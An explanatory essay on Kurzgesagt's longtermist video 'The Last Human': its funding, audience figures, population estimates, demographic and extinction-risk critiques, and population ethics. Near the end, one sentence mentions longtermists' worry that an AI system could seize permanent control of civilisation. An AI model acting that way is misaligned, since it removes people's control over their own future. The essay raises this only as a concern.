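# Kurzgesagt's "The Last Human – A Glimpse Into The Far Future" (2022) and longtermism

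## The video, who paid for it and how many people it reached

*The Last Human – A Glimpse Into The Far Future* is an animated YouTube video about how many people may yet be born. Kurzgesagt, a German animation and design studio, published it on 28 June 2022 in partnership with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It runs for 12 minutes and 31 seconds.

Philipp Dettmer founded Kurzgesagt in Munich in 2013, shortly after graduating from the city's University of Applied Sciences. The name is German for "in a nutshell". The studio explains science, technology, history and philosophy in flat, colourful animation. Its English-language channel had about 25.8 million subscribers in 2026. In *A little about us*, the studio describes its mission as making science and humanism appealing to as many people as possible, and says it thinks a utopian future is possible.

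The video introduces viewers to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Longtermism*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues for this view from three premises: the lives of future individuals matter, there could be a vast number of them, and people today can affect how the long-run future goes. It does not hold that only future generations matter. It calls longtermism partly an offshoot of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many longtermists belong to that movement.

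Kurzgesagt's narrator begins by observing that people have always believed they were living in the end times, and that this belief encourages short-term thinking. He then says that the present generation may really be living at a critical moment. To explain why, he asks when the last human will be born and how many people there will ever be. Kurzgesagt then estimates how many people would live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth, settled the solar system or spread through the galaxy.

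Kurzgesagt linked to the 80,000 Hours article in the video's description. In the first days, it invited viewers there "to learn more about longtermism" and about what they could do now for future generations. By May 2025 it had rewritten the invitation without the word "longtermism". It now wrote that the effect of viewers' actions on future generations might be the most important thing about those actions, and that this idea had "some surprising moral implications". The current version of the article quotes a book that came out after the video, so the first viewers to follow the link must have read an earlier version.

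### The other longtermist video of 2022

That book is *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, who is often mistaken for the sponsor of *The Last Human*. He sponsored a different Kurzgesagt video, *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?*, published seven weeks later, on the book's release day in August 2022. Its credit reads "sponsored by the author, Will MacAskill" and does not name Open Philanthropy. MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, the organisation to which Kurzgesagt had sent viewers in June, which helps explain the confusion.

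The two videos also make different arguments. In the August video, Kurzgesagt argued that civilisations have collapsed before, that nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic could cause a modern collapse, and that humanity would most likely recover. It said one way to protect that recovery is to stop burning coal, which survivors would need to rebuild industry. *The Last Human* is about the size of the future that would be lost if humanity went extinct, not about recovery after a collapse.

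### Open Philanthropy's contracts

Open Philanthropy is based in San Francisco and works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. On 18 November 2025, it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*). In a press release the same day, it said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

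Kurzgesagt explained the sponsorship on its project page, *The Last Human on Earth*, by saying that the studio and the funder shared an interest in what humanity's far future might look like. The money came through contracts, and Open Philanthropy has published three of them. It described the earliest in *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* and the next in *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*. It placed the latest, which its grants list labels "Video Production (2023)", within its work on building a community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks.

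| Date | Amount | Published purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) over two years | Videos on topics relevant to effective altruism and humanity's long-run future; translation of existing videos |
| March 2022 | €2,658,344 (about $2,978,000) | Short videos for platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts, some of them on the same topics |
| 2023 | €1,600,000 (about $1,700,000) | Videos on the same topics |

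The contracts total €6,672,144. That is a minimum, because Open Philanthropy notes on each page that it does not usually publish its contractor agreements. Some accounts of the studio's finances mention a grant of €2.97 million in March 2022. This figure appears to be the dollar value of the short-form contract, mislabelled as euros.

None of the three contract descriptions names *The Last Human*, but the December 2021 contract is the only one that fits. Open Philanthropy signed it half a year before the release, and it covered this kind of film. The March 2022 contract was for short clips, and the 2023 contract came too late to pay for the video. The December 2021 contract also covered translation, and in a comment on the video's page Kurzgesagt announced channels in six more languages: Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean.

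The cost of this one video is unknown. On *Let's create together!*, its page for prospective partners, Kurzgesagt offers a sponsor's credit to anyone who covers a video's production costs and shows *The Last Human* as a featured project, but the page doesn't give a price.

### Views, clicks and sign-ups

The video had 4.2 million views by 4 July 2022, six days after its release. It had 12,386,076 by 8 May 2024 and 13,859,945, with about 530,000 likes, by 14 May 2025, the date of the latest available count. Roughly 30 per cent of those views came in the first week. Between the 2024 and 2025 counts, the video was still gaining about 4,000 views a day, which is unusual for an online video of its age. Kurzgesagt's March 2020 explainer on the coronavirus has a much larger audience, with more than 89 million views.

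These view totals don't show how many people the video reached, because some people watched more than once, a classroom showing counts as a single view, and the totals leave out the versions on Kurzgesagt's other language channels.

On 4 July 2022, a commenter called Bella, who had access to the statistics of 80,000 Hours, reported that 3,134 people had clicked through from the video to the article on longtermism, or about one for every 1,340 views at the time. Of those visitors, 85 subscribed to the 80,000 Hours newsletter. The comment appears under Lizka (2022), *Kurzgesagt*, a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main message board.

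Bella gave the newsletter's conversion rate as 2.24 per cent, against an average of 4.2 per cent for the whole site, but 85 out of 3,134 is 2.7 per cent. Bella did not explain the calculation. Perhaps the analytics software divided by a larger number, such as one that included repeat visits. By either figure, visitors from Kurzgesagt signed up less often than the site's usual visitors, whose average rate would have produced about 132 subscribers. If the first week's rates had held until May 2025, the video would have produced about 10,300 clicks and 280 subscribers in all, but nobody has published the later figures.

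These numbers measure immediate action, and there was very little of it, with one newsletter subscriber for about every 49,000 views. They don't measure how many people the video persuaded. Someone could accept the whole argument and never open the description box, particularly if they were watching on a television. They might also look up longtermism a month later, in which case 80,000 Hours would record a visitor from a search engine. The numbers could also overstate the video's influence, because Lizka shared it with the EA Forum on the day it came out, and some of those who clicked may already have been longtermists. For a funder hoping to recruit people directly, one subscriber per 49,000 views is a poor return. A funder who wanted millions of people to encounter the idea once would be fairly pleased with the number of views.

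The comments under the video suggest more enthusiasm than the click counts do. One viewer had expected an existential crisis and instead found one of the channel's most hopeful videos. Another wrote that "many people need this". But YouTube shows popular comments first by default, and William Kiely, a reader of the EA Forum, noticed that a smaller share were very positive when he sorted them by date. Neither order gives a representative sample of the audience, because most viewers didn't comment.

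An experiment could give better evidence, and Van der Schelde, Tulin and Lee of Erasmus University Rotterdam have run one on a different Kurzgesagt video, about responsibility for climate change. They showed British respondents chapters of the video, varying details such as the narrator's gender and whether the message was fearful or hopeful, and asked how trustworthy, reliable, engaging and entertaining each chapter was. Many respondents did not notice the changes. They tended to trust the video more if they found it entertaining or thought it aimed to inform, and less if they thought it aimed to assign blame.

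This gives some reason to think that viewers respond well to a polished Kurzgesagt film. It doesn't show whether the film changed anyone's mind, because van der Schelde and colleagues measured opinions of the video and did not compare viewers with people who had not seen it. To measure how *The Last Human* affected people's views, a researcher would have to randomly assign them to watch it or something else, then ask both groups about future generations, ideally again some months later. No such study of the video is known.

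### Whether the movement's surveys mention Kurzgesagt

Another approach is to ask people already in effective altruism how they first heard of it, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities does in a regular survey. Sleegers and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2022* that 22.6 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact, 13.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours and 13.1 per cent from a book, article or blog post. They do not name Kurzgesagt in their results. In the 2024 round, 2 per cent of men and 0.4 per cent of women gave a video other than a TED talk as their first source, with no separate figure for Kurzgesagt.

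A single popular programme can show up clearly in this survey's results. When a reader asked which podcasts had brought people in, Sleegers and Moss checked the written answers and found that Sam Harris's show accounted for 62.6 per cent of podcast mentions. They published no similar breakdown for videos.

Kurzgesagt's viewers might be easier to find among younger people. Harris (2023), in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, looked at 63 British teenagers, aged 15 to 18, who had been offered places on his educational programmes and already knew the term "effective altruism". YouTube or a TED talk was the main source for three of them (5 per cent), and eight (13 per cent) mentioned either one at all. Harris's categories do not separate Kurzgesagt from the rest of YouTube. The sample is also small, and David Moss pointed out in reply that a finding of 11 per cent in a group of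 63 is compatible with a true figure from about 5 to 21 per cent.

Kurzgesagt's absence from these results is weak evidence that the video failed to recruit. The 2022 survey had a little over 3,500 respondents. Even if ten of the 85 newsletter subscribers had joined the movement and completed the survey, they would have made up 0.3 per cent of the sample, too few to appear separately in a chart. The survey question is also a poor fit because it concerns effective altruism rather than longtermism, the video's subject. A viewer who liked the video and later heard the movement's name from a friend would correctly answer "personal contact".

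### The price of a viewer's attention

Funders who cannot measure persuasion sometimes count attention and adjust it for quality. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a formula for doing so. They designed it for videos about the risks of artificial intelligence, but the arithmetic works for any video:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

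Qa is the importance of the audience, with the average person set at 1. Qf is how much a minute of the video conveys compared with a minute of a reference video. Qm, which runs from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches the one the funder wants to spread. Dividing the result by the cost gives a figure per dollar.

Only the view count and length of *The Last Human* are public. If every viewer had watched to the end, the total viewing time would be about 173 million minutes. Kurzgesagt can see the average share of the video that viewers watched in its YouTube statistics but has not published it. Abramovitch and Austin use 33 per cent where they have no data, which would give 57 million minutes. Michaël Trazzi, a video maker who disputed several of their inputs, reported about 40 per cent for a good 12-minute video of his own, which would give 69 million.

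The video's undisclosed cost matters more. Charging the entire December 2021 contract to this one video gives about 22 viewer-minutes per dollar at the 33 per cent rate. That is surely far too low, because the contract paid for two years of videos and translations. Abramovitch and Austin found that good channels in their field deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. With all three quality weights set at 1, *The Last Human* would reach the bottom of that range if it cost about $380,000 or less. Abramovitch and Austin also subtract a channel's own revenue from its costs, so a full calculation would need the advertising income from nearly 14 million views, which Kurzgesagt has not published either.

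The weights are a matter of judgement, and even the supposedly hard inputs can change the result a lot. Abramovitch and Austin first estimated that Trazzi's short videos produced 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi replied that they had his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten and had overstated his costs, and he calculated 389. Abramovitch accepted that the data might contain mistakes but kept the cost estimate, arguing that unpaid work should count at its market price. Trazzi had his own statistics, whereas an outsider assessing *The Last Human* has to guess both the share watched and the cost before applying any weights.

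## How the video counts future people

Kurzgesagt starts with the people already born, about 117 billion in the last 200,000 years, roughly 7 per cent of whom are alive now. It estimates how many are still to come by choosing how long humanity might last and multiplying that by a number of births per year. The narrator tells viewers to take the results "with a gigantic grain of salt".

The video's birth rate is based on the UN's 2019 population projections. In the source document for the video, Kurzgesagt divided the 629.6 million births projected for 2095 to 2100 by five, which gives about 126 million a year, and rounded this to 125 million. It then assumed that rate for the rest of human history. The narrator admits that stable birth rates are "pretty unlikely" but asks viewers to pretend they will be stable, to keep the thought experiment simple.

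The video estimates humanity's time on Earth from the fossil record. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and some last ten million. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so a typical lifespan would leave them another 800,000.

| Assumption | Calculation | People yet to be born |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species | 800,000 years × 125 million births a year | 100 trillion |
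| People stay on Earth and last as long as the most durable mammals | 9.75 million years × 125 million births a year | 1.2 quadrillion |
| People settle the galaxy | 100 billion stars × 10 billion years × 100 million births a year at each star | 10²⁹ (a 1 with 29 zeros) |
| People use everything in the galaxy that could support life | 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years ÷ (10,000 kg × 100 years) | 10⁴² |

The video also considers a scenario between staying on Earth and settling the galaxy, in which people spread through the solar system. Kurzgesagt gives no total for this scenario, only "orders of magnitude more" people than on Earth. The scenario also matters to the argument because once people live in many places, only a catastrophe across the whole solar system could kill everyone, so humanity might survive for billions of years.

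The estimate for Earth is the strongest part of the count because it assumes no new technology and slightly fewer births a year than today. A viewer who thinks humans will never settle the galaxy can ignore the last two rows and still count 100 trillion future people, about 856 times as many as have ever been born. The total for Earth could be higher, since the planet should remain habitable for about 500 million years. At 125 million births a year, that would mean 62.5 quadrillion people.

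### A mistake in the largest number

Kurzgesagt took the figure of 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years from a 2005 paper by M. N. Mautner, who estimated how much living matter the galaxy could support and for how long. One kilogram-year is one kilogram of living matter for one year. In its source document, Kurzgesagt assumed that people live for 100 years and need about 10,000 times their own biomass in other living things for food, medicine and materials. But it divided by 10,000 kilograms per person, which is right only if a person weighs one kilogram. Someone weighing 60 kilograms would need 600,000 kilograms, or 60 million kilogram-years over a lifetime. The total would then be about 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ people, one-sixtieth of the published 10⁴².

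The factor of 10,000 is also doubtful. Kurzgesagt used the rule that about a tenth of the energy passes from one level of a food chain to the next, and put plants at level one and people at level four. That is three steps, which gives a factor of 1,000. With both corrections, the answer is about 1.7 × 10⁴¹.

The narrator also describes dividing the galaxy's total energy by the energy one person needs, but the source document contains only the calculation with biomass. These mistakes don't affect the video's conclusion, because the 100 trillion figure doesn't depend on them, and whether the largest number has 40 zeros or 42 is unlikely to change anyone's view of extinction.

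### Possible lives and expected lives

A bigger problem is that most of these numbers describe what could happen. To get the expected number of future lives, Kurzgesagt would have to weight each possible future by its probability, and it doesn't give any probabilities. Newberry, one of its advisers on the script, had already estimated the expected number in *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). His estimate was at least 100 trillion lives if people stay on Earth, and about 10³⁰ if he included space settlement and digital people, meaning minds that run on computers.

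His Earth figure matches the video's, but he too relied on the UN's 2019 projections and the lifespan of mammal species, so it doesn't independently confirm the video's figure. He multiplied 11 billion lives per century by a million years. He also added an argument that a million years is a cautious average, even though people might destroy themselves much sooner. Human-made dangers can cut the million years to zero at worst, while controlling them could add hundreds of millions. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of dying out almost immediately, a 49 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 million. The average is about 5.5 million years, nearly all of it from the 1 per cent chance.

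By the same reasoning, space settlement accounts for most of the total. Newberry put the number of lives in a fully settled solar system at about 10²⁷, so even a one-in-a-million chance of settling it contributes 10²¹. He also estimated 10²⁸ lives for an "extremely conservative reader", who gives settling the solar system a one-in-10,000 chance, rules out anything farther away and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital people. Multiplying these inputs directly gives only about 10²³, and Newberry doesn't explain why his answer is 100,000 times higher. One possible reason is that he used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws its inputs at random from ranges, so a few very large draws can pull up the average. He calls the report a working draft that likely contains errors.

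Even 10²³ is a billion times the Earth figure. The video's galactic scenario would add at least 100 trillion expected lives unless its probability were below one in a quadrillion. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that people will never settle the galaxy, or could tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a trillion. That difference changes the total by a factor of a billion.

### If births keep falling

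Newberry's space estimates assume that people will fill the room available to them. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticised this method in a podcast interview, Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad*. He said that land and food used to limit populations, so a region's capacity was once a good guide to its population. Now parents decide how many children to have, and richer countries tend to have fewer births. Kurzgesagt's Earth scenario assumes that births never fall, though it doesn't assume a full planet.

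A small change to that assumption removes almost everyone. At the 132 million births that Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give for 2025, a generation of 30 years contains about 4 billion people. If each generation has 0.8 times as many births as the last, the total is

4 billion × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 4 billion ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 billion.

That total is one five-thousandth of the video's lowest figure, even without a war, asteroid strike or plague. The assumed birth rate is about 1.64 children per woman, compared with the roughly 2.05 needed to replace a generation. If births fell by only 1 per cent per generation, the total would still be just 400 billion. For it to reach 100 trillion, births could fall by only 0.004 per cent per generation.

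In *With a Whimper* (2023), the economists Geruso and Spears reached a similar result using a demographic model that follows people born in the same period as they age, have children and die. They used the UN's central projection until 2100 and then let every country move to the US fertility rate of 1.66. In this scenario, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, and annual births would drop below 10 million by 2445, a level they estimate the world was at around 800 BCE. For long-run rates between 1.0 and 1.8, they put the total at 20 or 30 billion, though their percentages imply about 35 billion at 1.8.

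Geruso and Spears's best evidence that low fertility could last is that it has lasted so far. In 27 countries with good records, the average number of children a woman has in her lifetime has fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950, and it hasn't returned to 2 in any of them. They also cite Raftery and Ševčíková's forecast of a 90 per cent chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300.

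Newer projections of world population are mostly lower than the one Kurzgesagt used. The 2019 edition of the UN's *World Population Prospects*, which the video drew on, projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The 2024 edition, which the UN Population Division still presents as its flagship report, projects a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick projected a much earlier peak, of 9 billion in 2056, in a paper of August 2026, as the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究* (2026).

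The size of the population after the peak is far less certain. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a researcher at the institute. In his central scenario, where fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, the population falls to about 4.2 billion. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. So 125 million births a year is a reasonable guess for this century, but close to arbitrary for the 8,000 centuries after it.

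A longtermist can reply that the 20 billion figure is right only if the decline continues almost to the last couple. If births fell to 10 million a year and then held steady for 800,000 years, another 8 trillion people would be born. Geruso and Spears also call it "silly" to follow the projection down forever. They worry that a smaller population would be easier for some other disaster to wipe out, and they want longtermists to take depopulation seriously as a danger to the long future.

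Geruso and Spears are less convincing about what might reverse the decline over very long periods. For example, a religious or cultural group might keep having large families until it makes up most of the population. They answer that such groups' birth rates are falling too, that many of their children leave, and that in one simulation it would take about seven centuries for this to have a major global effect. This is a good reason not to count on a reversal by 2300, but seven centuries is less than a thousandth of the time in the video's shortest scenario. They also doubt that artificial wombs or digital minds will arrive before there are too few scientists and engineers to develop them, although they don't claim to know.

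### If the danger never passes

The count also assumes that people survive for all those years. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, call it r, humanity can expect to last 1/r years, and the expected number of future births is

125 million ÷ r.

Toby Ord, a philosopher whose estimates Newberry cites, puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. If that were all extinction risk and it never fell, the annual risk, r, would be about 0.18 per cent, and humanity could expect about another 550 years, with about 69 billion births. Ord's figure also covers catastrophes that people survive, so this calculation overstates the risk of extinction. The formula gives the video's 100 trillion only if the risk averages one in 800,000 a year.

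Thorstad argues that longtermists often hide this requirement by switching between the total risk of extinction over the whole future and the risk in a single century. His example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, enough for about 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of 1 per cent would then save 100 million lives in expectation, which makes even that small reduction look better than any malaria programme. But the reduction is in the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a millionth of a per cent chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average about two in a million. A project that makes only this century safer doesn't lower the risk in the ten million centuries after it.

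Under the formula, if someone removed all extinction risk for the next 100 years and it then returned to its old level, the expected gain would be 12.5 billion births, exactly one century's worth, whatever the value of r. Thorstad compares the choice to a painful treatment with a 50 per cent chance of success. He would accept it at 34, with a long life ahead of him, but at 95 he might choose hospice care.

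Longtermists usually answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall if people get through it, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. They needn't be confident of this. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk soon falls to one in a million a year and stays there, that possibility alone is worth

0.1 × 125 million × 1,000,000 = 12.5 trillion births.

If people first have to survive a century at one-in-six odds, it is worth about 10.4 trillion. Either way, it swamps the 69 billion.

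Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis deserves such a high probability. Risk would have to fall enormously and stay low, whatever people later invented. The usual explanation for today's high risk is that technology is becoming more powerful, and presumably it will continue to. Kurzgesagt suggests that spreading through space could reduce the risk. This would protect people from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but less clearly from weapons that could travel wherever people do.

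He has also heard the reply about small probabilities many times. He told Pierson and Gibert that audiences offer to concede eight orders of magnitude for his doubts about population and nine for his doubts about the time of perils, and insist each time that longtermism survives. He answers that they have to add up the concessions for all the objections. Starting from the video's 10²⁹ people, those two concessions leave a trillion, and a third concession of eight orders of magnitude would leave 10,000.

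This is a fair point, but its force depends on how much each objection lowers the expected number of future people. If births have a 10 per cent chance of holding steady and risk has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling to one in a million a year, the chance of both is 1 per cent, and the expected number is still about 1.25 trillion, more than ten times the number of people born so far. The combined probability would have to be below about one in a thousand to bring the Earth count down to the number born so far. Thorstad's arguments make such a low probability a defensible view of the time of perils, though they don't establish it.

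### The Doomsday Argument

Kurzgesagt's narrator suggests that viewers are living at the very beginning of the human story. Under the Doomsday Argument, which grew out of work by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, such an early position is a reason to doubt that so many people will follow. If everyone who will ever live stood in line in order of birth, a random person would be unlikely to be near the front. Someone born today is roughly the 117 billionth human, which would put them in the first 0.12 per cent if the total reached 100 trillion.

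Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* explains how to turn this into a forecast. A random person has a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of the line. If so, the 117 billion births so far are between a quarter and three-quarters of the total, which is therefore between 156 and 468 billion. By the same reasoning, the chance that the total will reach 100 trillion is about one in 856.

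Newberry gives three answers. First, he points out that the Doomsday Argument is highly contentious, and that one rival principle, the self-indication assumption, cancels it completely. Under this assumption, people should think their own existence more likely if more people will ever exist. If the total could be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, a person's early place in the order of births favours the smaller total by 1,000 to one, and the fact that they exist favours the larger by the same amount. But the assumption favours any theory with more people in it before anyone has looked at other evidence, and many philosophers find that as hard to accept as the Doomsday Argument.

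He also notes that the argument doesn't imply a small expected future. The chance that the total exceeds a given number is inversely proportional to that number, so very large totals remain likely enough to make the average infinite if time is infinite. The mathematics is right, but it supports a large expected future less than it seems to, because the average is only about 5 trillion if the total can't exceed the video's 10²⁹. That would still be a vast future, but it is a twentieth of the video's lowest count and far below Newberry's 10³⁰.

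Finally, he answers that the argument supplies only a starting point, which other evidence can overturn. To raise the chance of a total of 100 trillion from one in 856 to one in two, that evidence would have to be about 856 times as likely if humanity has a long future as if it has a short one. The fossil record can't easily provide such evidence, because it covers species that faced asteroids and changing climates but never built nuclear weapons. Evidence that people can keep their inventions under control for thousands of years would be much better, but not enough time has passed for anyone to collect it.

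## Whether the number of possible people gives us duties today

At the end of the video, Kurzgesagt turns from counting future people to what the living owe them. It calls the unborn the largest group of people and "the most disenfranchised", and warns that "quadrillions of unborn humans are at our mercy".

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill relies on much the same three premises as 80,000 Hours: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make their lives go better. *The Last Human* argues at length only for the second. The narrator asserts the other two in a few sentences, and he doesn't name anything a viewer could do for people in the far future or give evidence that it would work. Rational Animations, another YouTube channel, followed its own video about the size of the future with a sequel based on MacAskill's book. There it conceded that a vast future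 isn't enough to justify longtermism, and it spent the video on the third premise.

Kurzgesagt also assumes, without arguing for it, that future lives will be good. Its narrator imagines billions of doctors curing cancer and billions of game developers "making life fun", and says that the future needn't be as grim as science fiction suggests. MacAskill takes the bad possibilities more seriously, pointing out that people also used scientific progress to build nuclear weapons and factory farms. If most future lives were miserable, having more of them would make the future worse.

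### Two claims about the unborn

The word "disenfranchised" fits some future people well, because someone born in 2200 will live with decisions made today but will have had no vote on them. MacAskill uses the word in this sense. In his example, a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will later cut herself on the pieces, the hiker should pick them up, whether the child comes by next week or in a hundred years.

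But the child in this example will exist whatever the hiker does. The video is mainly about extinction, which would mean that future people never live at all, rather than that they live worse lives. A person who never lives has not lost a vote or anything else. Kurzgesagt moves between these cases without marking the change. When the narrator speaks of building "a wonderful world for us and for them", he is saying that those who will live deserve a good world, and nearly everyone in this debate agrees. His warning that "so many people may never come to exist" depends on a further claim, that more people ought to live. Many philosophers reject that claim, and without it the video's huge totals add little to the case against extinction.

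### Whether it is a loss if people never exist

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose ten people are alive and each has a lifetime well-being score, where zero means a life neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Outcome | The ten people alive now | Later people | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 80 each | 1,000 people at 70 each | 70,800 |
| Extinction | 80 each | None | 800 |

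In the extinction outcome, the ten people have no children and die of old age. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so survival is better by 70,000 points. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction leaves nobody worse off here, so it isn't worse.

If a disaster kills the ten early and leaves them with 30 points each, extinction is then bad on both views, but the loss is 500 points on the person-affecting view and 70,500 on the total view.

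The best-known argument for the larger figure comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree.

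MacAskill also argues against the idea that adding a happy person is neutral. *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele, 2022) illustrates the problem with a world of two people, one at 2 points of wellbeing and the other at 3. Someone could add a third person at 4 points, or the same person at 5. If adding a happy person leaves a world exactly as good as before, both larger worlds are as good as the original, and so as good as each other. But the second is clearly better, since the third person is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

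The person-affecting case goes back to Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, well-being matters because it matters to someone. Later defenders, including Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel, argue that the reasons to benefit people depend on those people existing. Frick compares this to promising, where people have a reason to keep the promises they make but no reason to make promises just so they can keep them.

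These philosophers can answer the argument about the third person by denying that "neutral" means "equally good". They can say that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without them. Many of them also think that creating a miserable person is bad. Together, these views can make extinction look like an improvement, because miserable future lives would count against humanity's survival while happy ones would not count in its favour.

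### The costs of each view

The total view leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at 100 points each have a total of 1 trillion points. Two trillion people at 1 point each have 2 trillion, so on the total view the second world is better, even though every life in it is barely worth living. The same arithmetic applies to sacrifices by people alive today. Taking 80 points from each of 8 billion people removes 640 billion points. The video's 100 trillion future people on Earth would more than make up for this if each of their lives were worth a hundredth of a point.

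The person-affecting view has trouble with the nearly universal belief that people who will live deserve a good world. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it leads to different people being born. Suppose a government uses up a country's soil and water, and people 200 years later have lives worth 40 points. Under a more careful policy, other people would have had lives worth 80. The people with lives worth 40 can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit also made famous.

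Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply the person-affecting view to climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If harm requires a victim who would otherwise have been better off, governments have almost no duty to prevent that damage, a conclusion Greaves and MacAskill call "clearly incorrect". Some person-affecting philosophers avoid this conclusion by matching each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other and comparing how well the two fare. This version of the view gives people a reason to improve the lives of whoever will exist, but no reason to increase their number. It is the most attractive version and supports about half of what the video says.

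The philosopher Kieran Setiya drew a similar distinction when he reviewed *What We Owe the Future* for the *Boston Review* in 2022. He argued that people should care about improving the lives of those who will exist, rather than about how many good lives there will be. If he is right, the difference Parfit described between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is not enormous.

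Steele replies that neutrality about adding people has an implausible implication. She starts with two people at 3 points of well-being each. If adding people is neutral, adding a third at 3 makes the world no better. Suppose the same three people instead have 3, 4 and 1. That world is worse than three people at 3, because it has less well-being and shares it less equally, so it can't be better than the original pair either. Yet one of the original two has gained a point and nobody has lost anything, so neutrality implies that adding a newcomer with a life worth living can cancel out someone else's gain.

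On a larger scale, this means that world peace might not be better than extinction, even though peace would be far better for everyone alive, because it would also bring many new people into existence. This result is much stranger than anything Setiya intended. It depends on how a neutral view compares worlds with the same number of people, and Steele accepts that someone may still find a version of the view that avoids it.

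Steele thinks opponents of longtermism would do better to dispute its factual assumptions. Wilkinson reaches much the same view in *How to neglect the long term*, after proving several results about the theoretical drawbacks of rejecting longtermism on moral grounds. Steele returned to the subject in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Thorstad himself disputes longtermists' estimates of future population and extinction risk.

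### Whether large numbers make the far future a priority

Someone could accept the total view and still spend all their money on fighting malaria, if nothing they did would reliably affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this would be a mistake. They defend strong longtermism, which holds that the most important thing about our actions today is their effect on the far future. A weaker view holds that the future is one key priority among several. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he was very confident of the weaker view and less happy to defend the stronger one in public.

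Greaves and MacAskill accept that the expected effects of some decisions fade over time. But extinction is permanent, so preventing it could make a lasting difference. They compare ways of preventing catastrophe with insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000. The table gives their estimates of how many lives each $100 would save, or add to the future, under three assumptions about the expected number of future people.

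| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10²⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The number in the first column, 100 trillion, is also the video's lowest count. There, bed nets beat asteroid detection by a factor of about 800 and slightly beat pandemic prevention. Only AI safety beats bed nets, and Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence for that estimate. So even a viewer who accepts the total view and the video's figure for Earth has only a shaky case for putting the far future first. The case becomes strong only with the much larger numbers that depend on space settlement or digital minds.

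Some longtermists worry that an AI system, or a dictator using one, could take permanent control of a civilisation that goes on to have a huge population. Preventing this would improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, so its value doesn't depend on whether creating extra people is good.

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines how long the benefits of preventing a catastrophe would have to last. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by some tiny amount, p. If it succeeds, people on Earth go on to enjoy 6 billion healthy years every year, until another catastrophe destroys them or some other event makes the original rescue irrelevant. If the chance of such an event is r per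 year, the expected benefit is roughly

p × 6 billion ÷ r.

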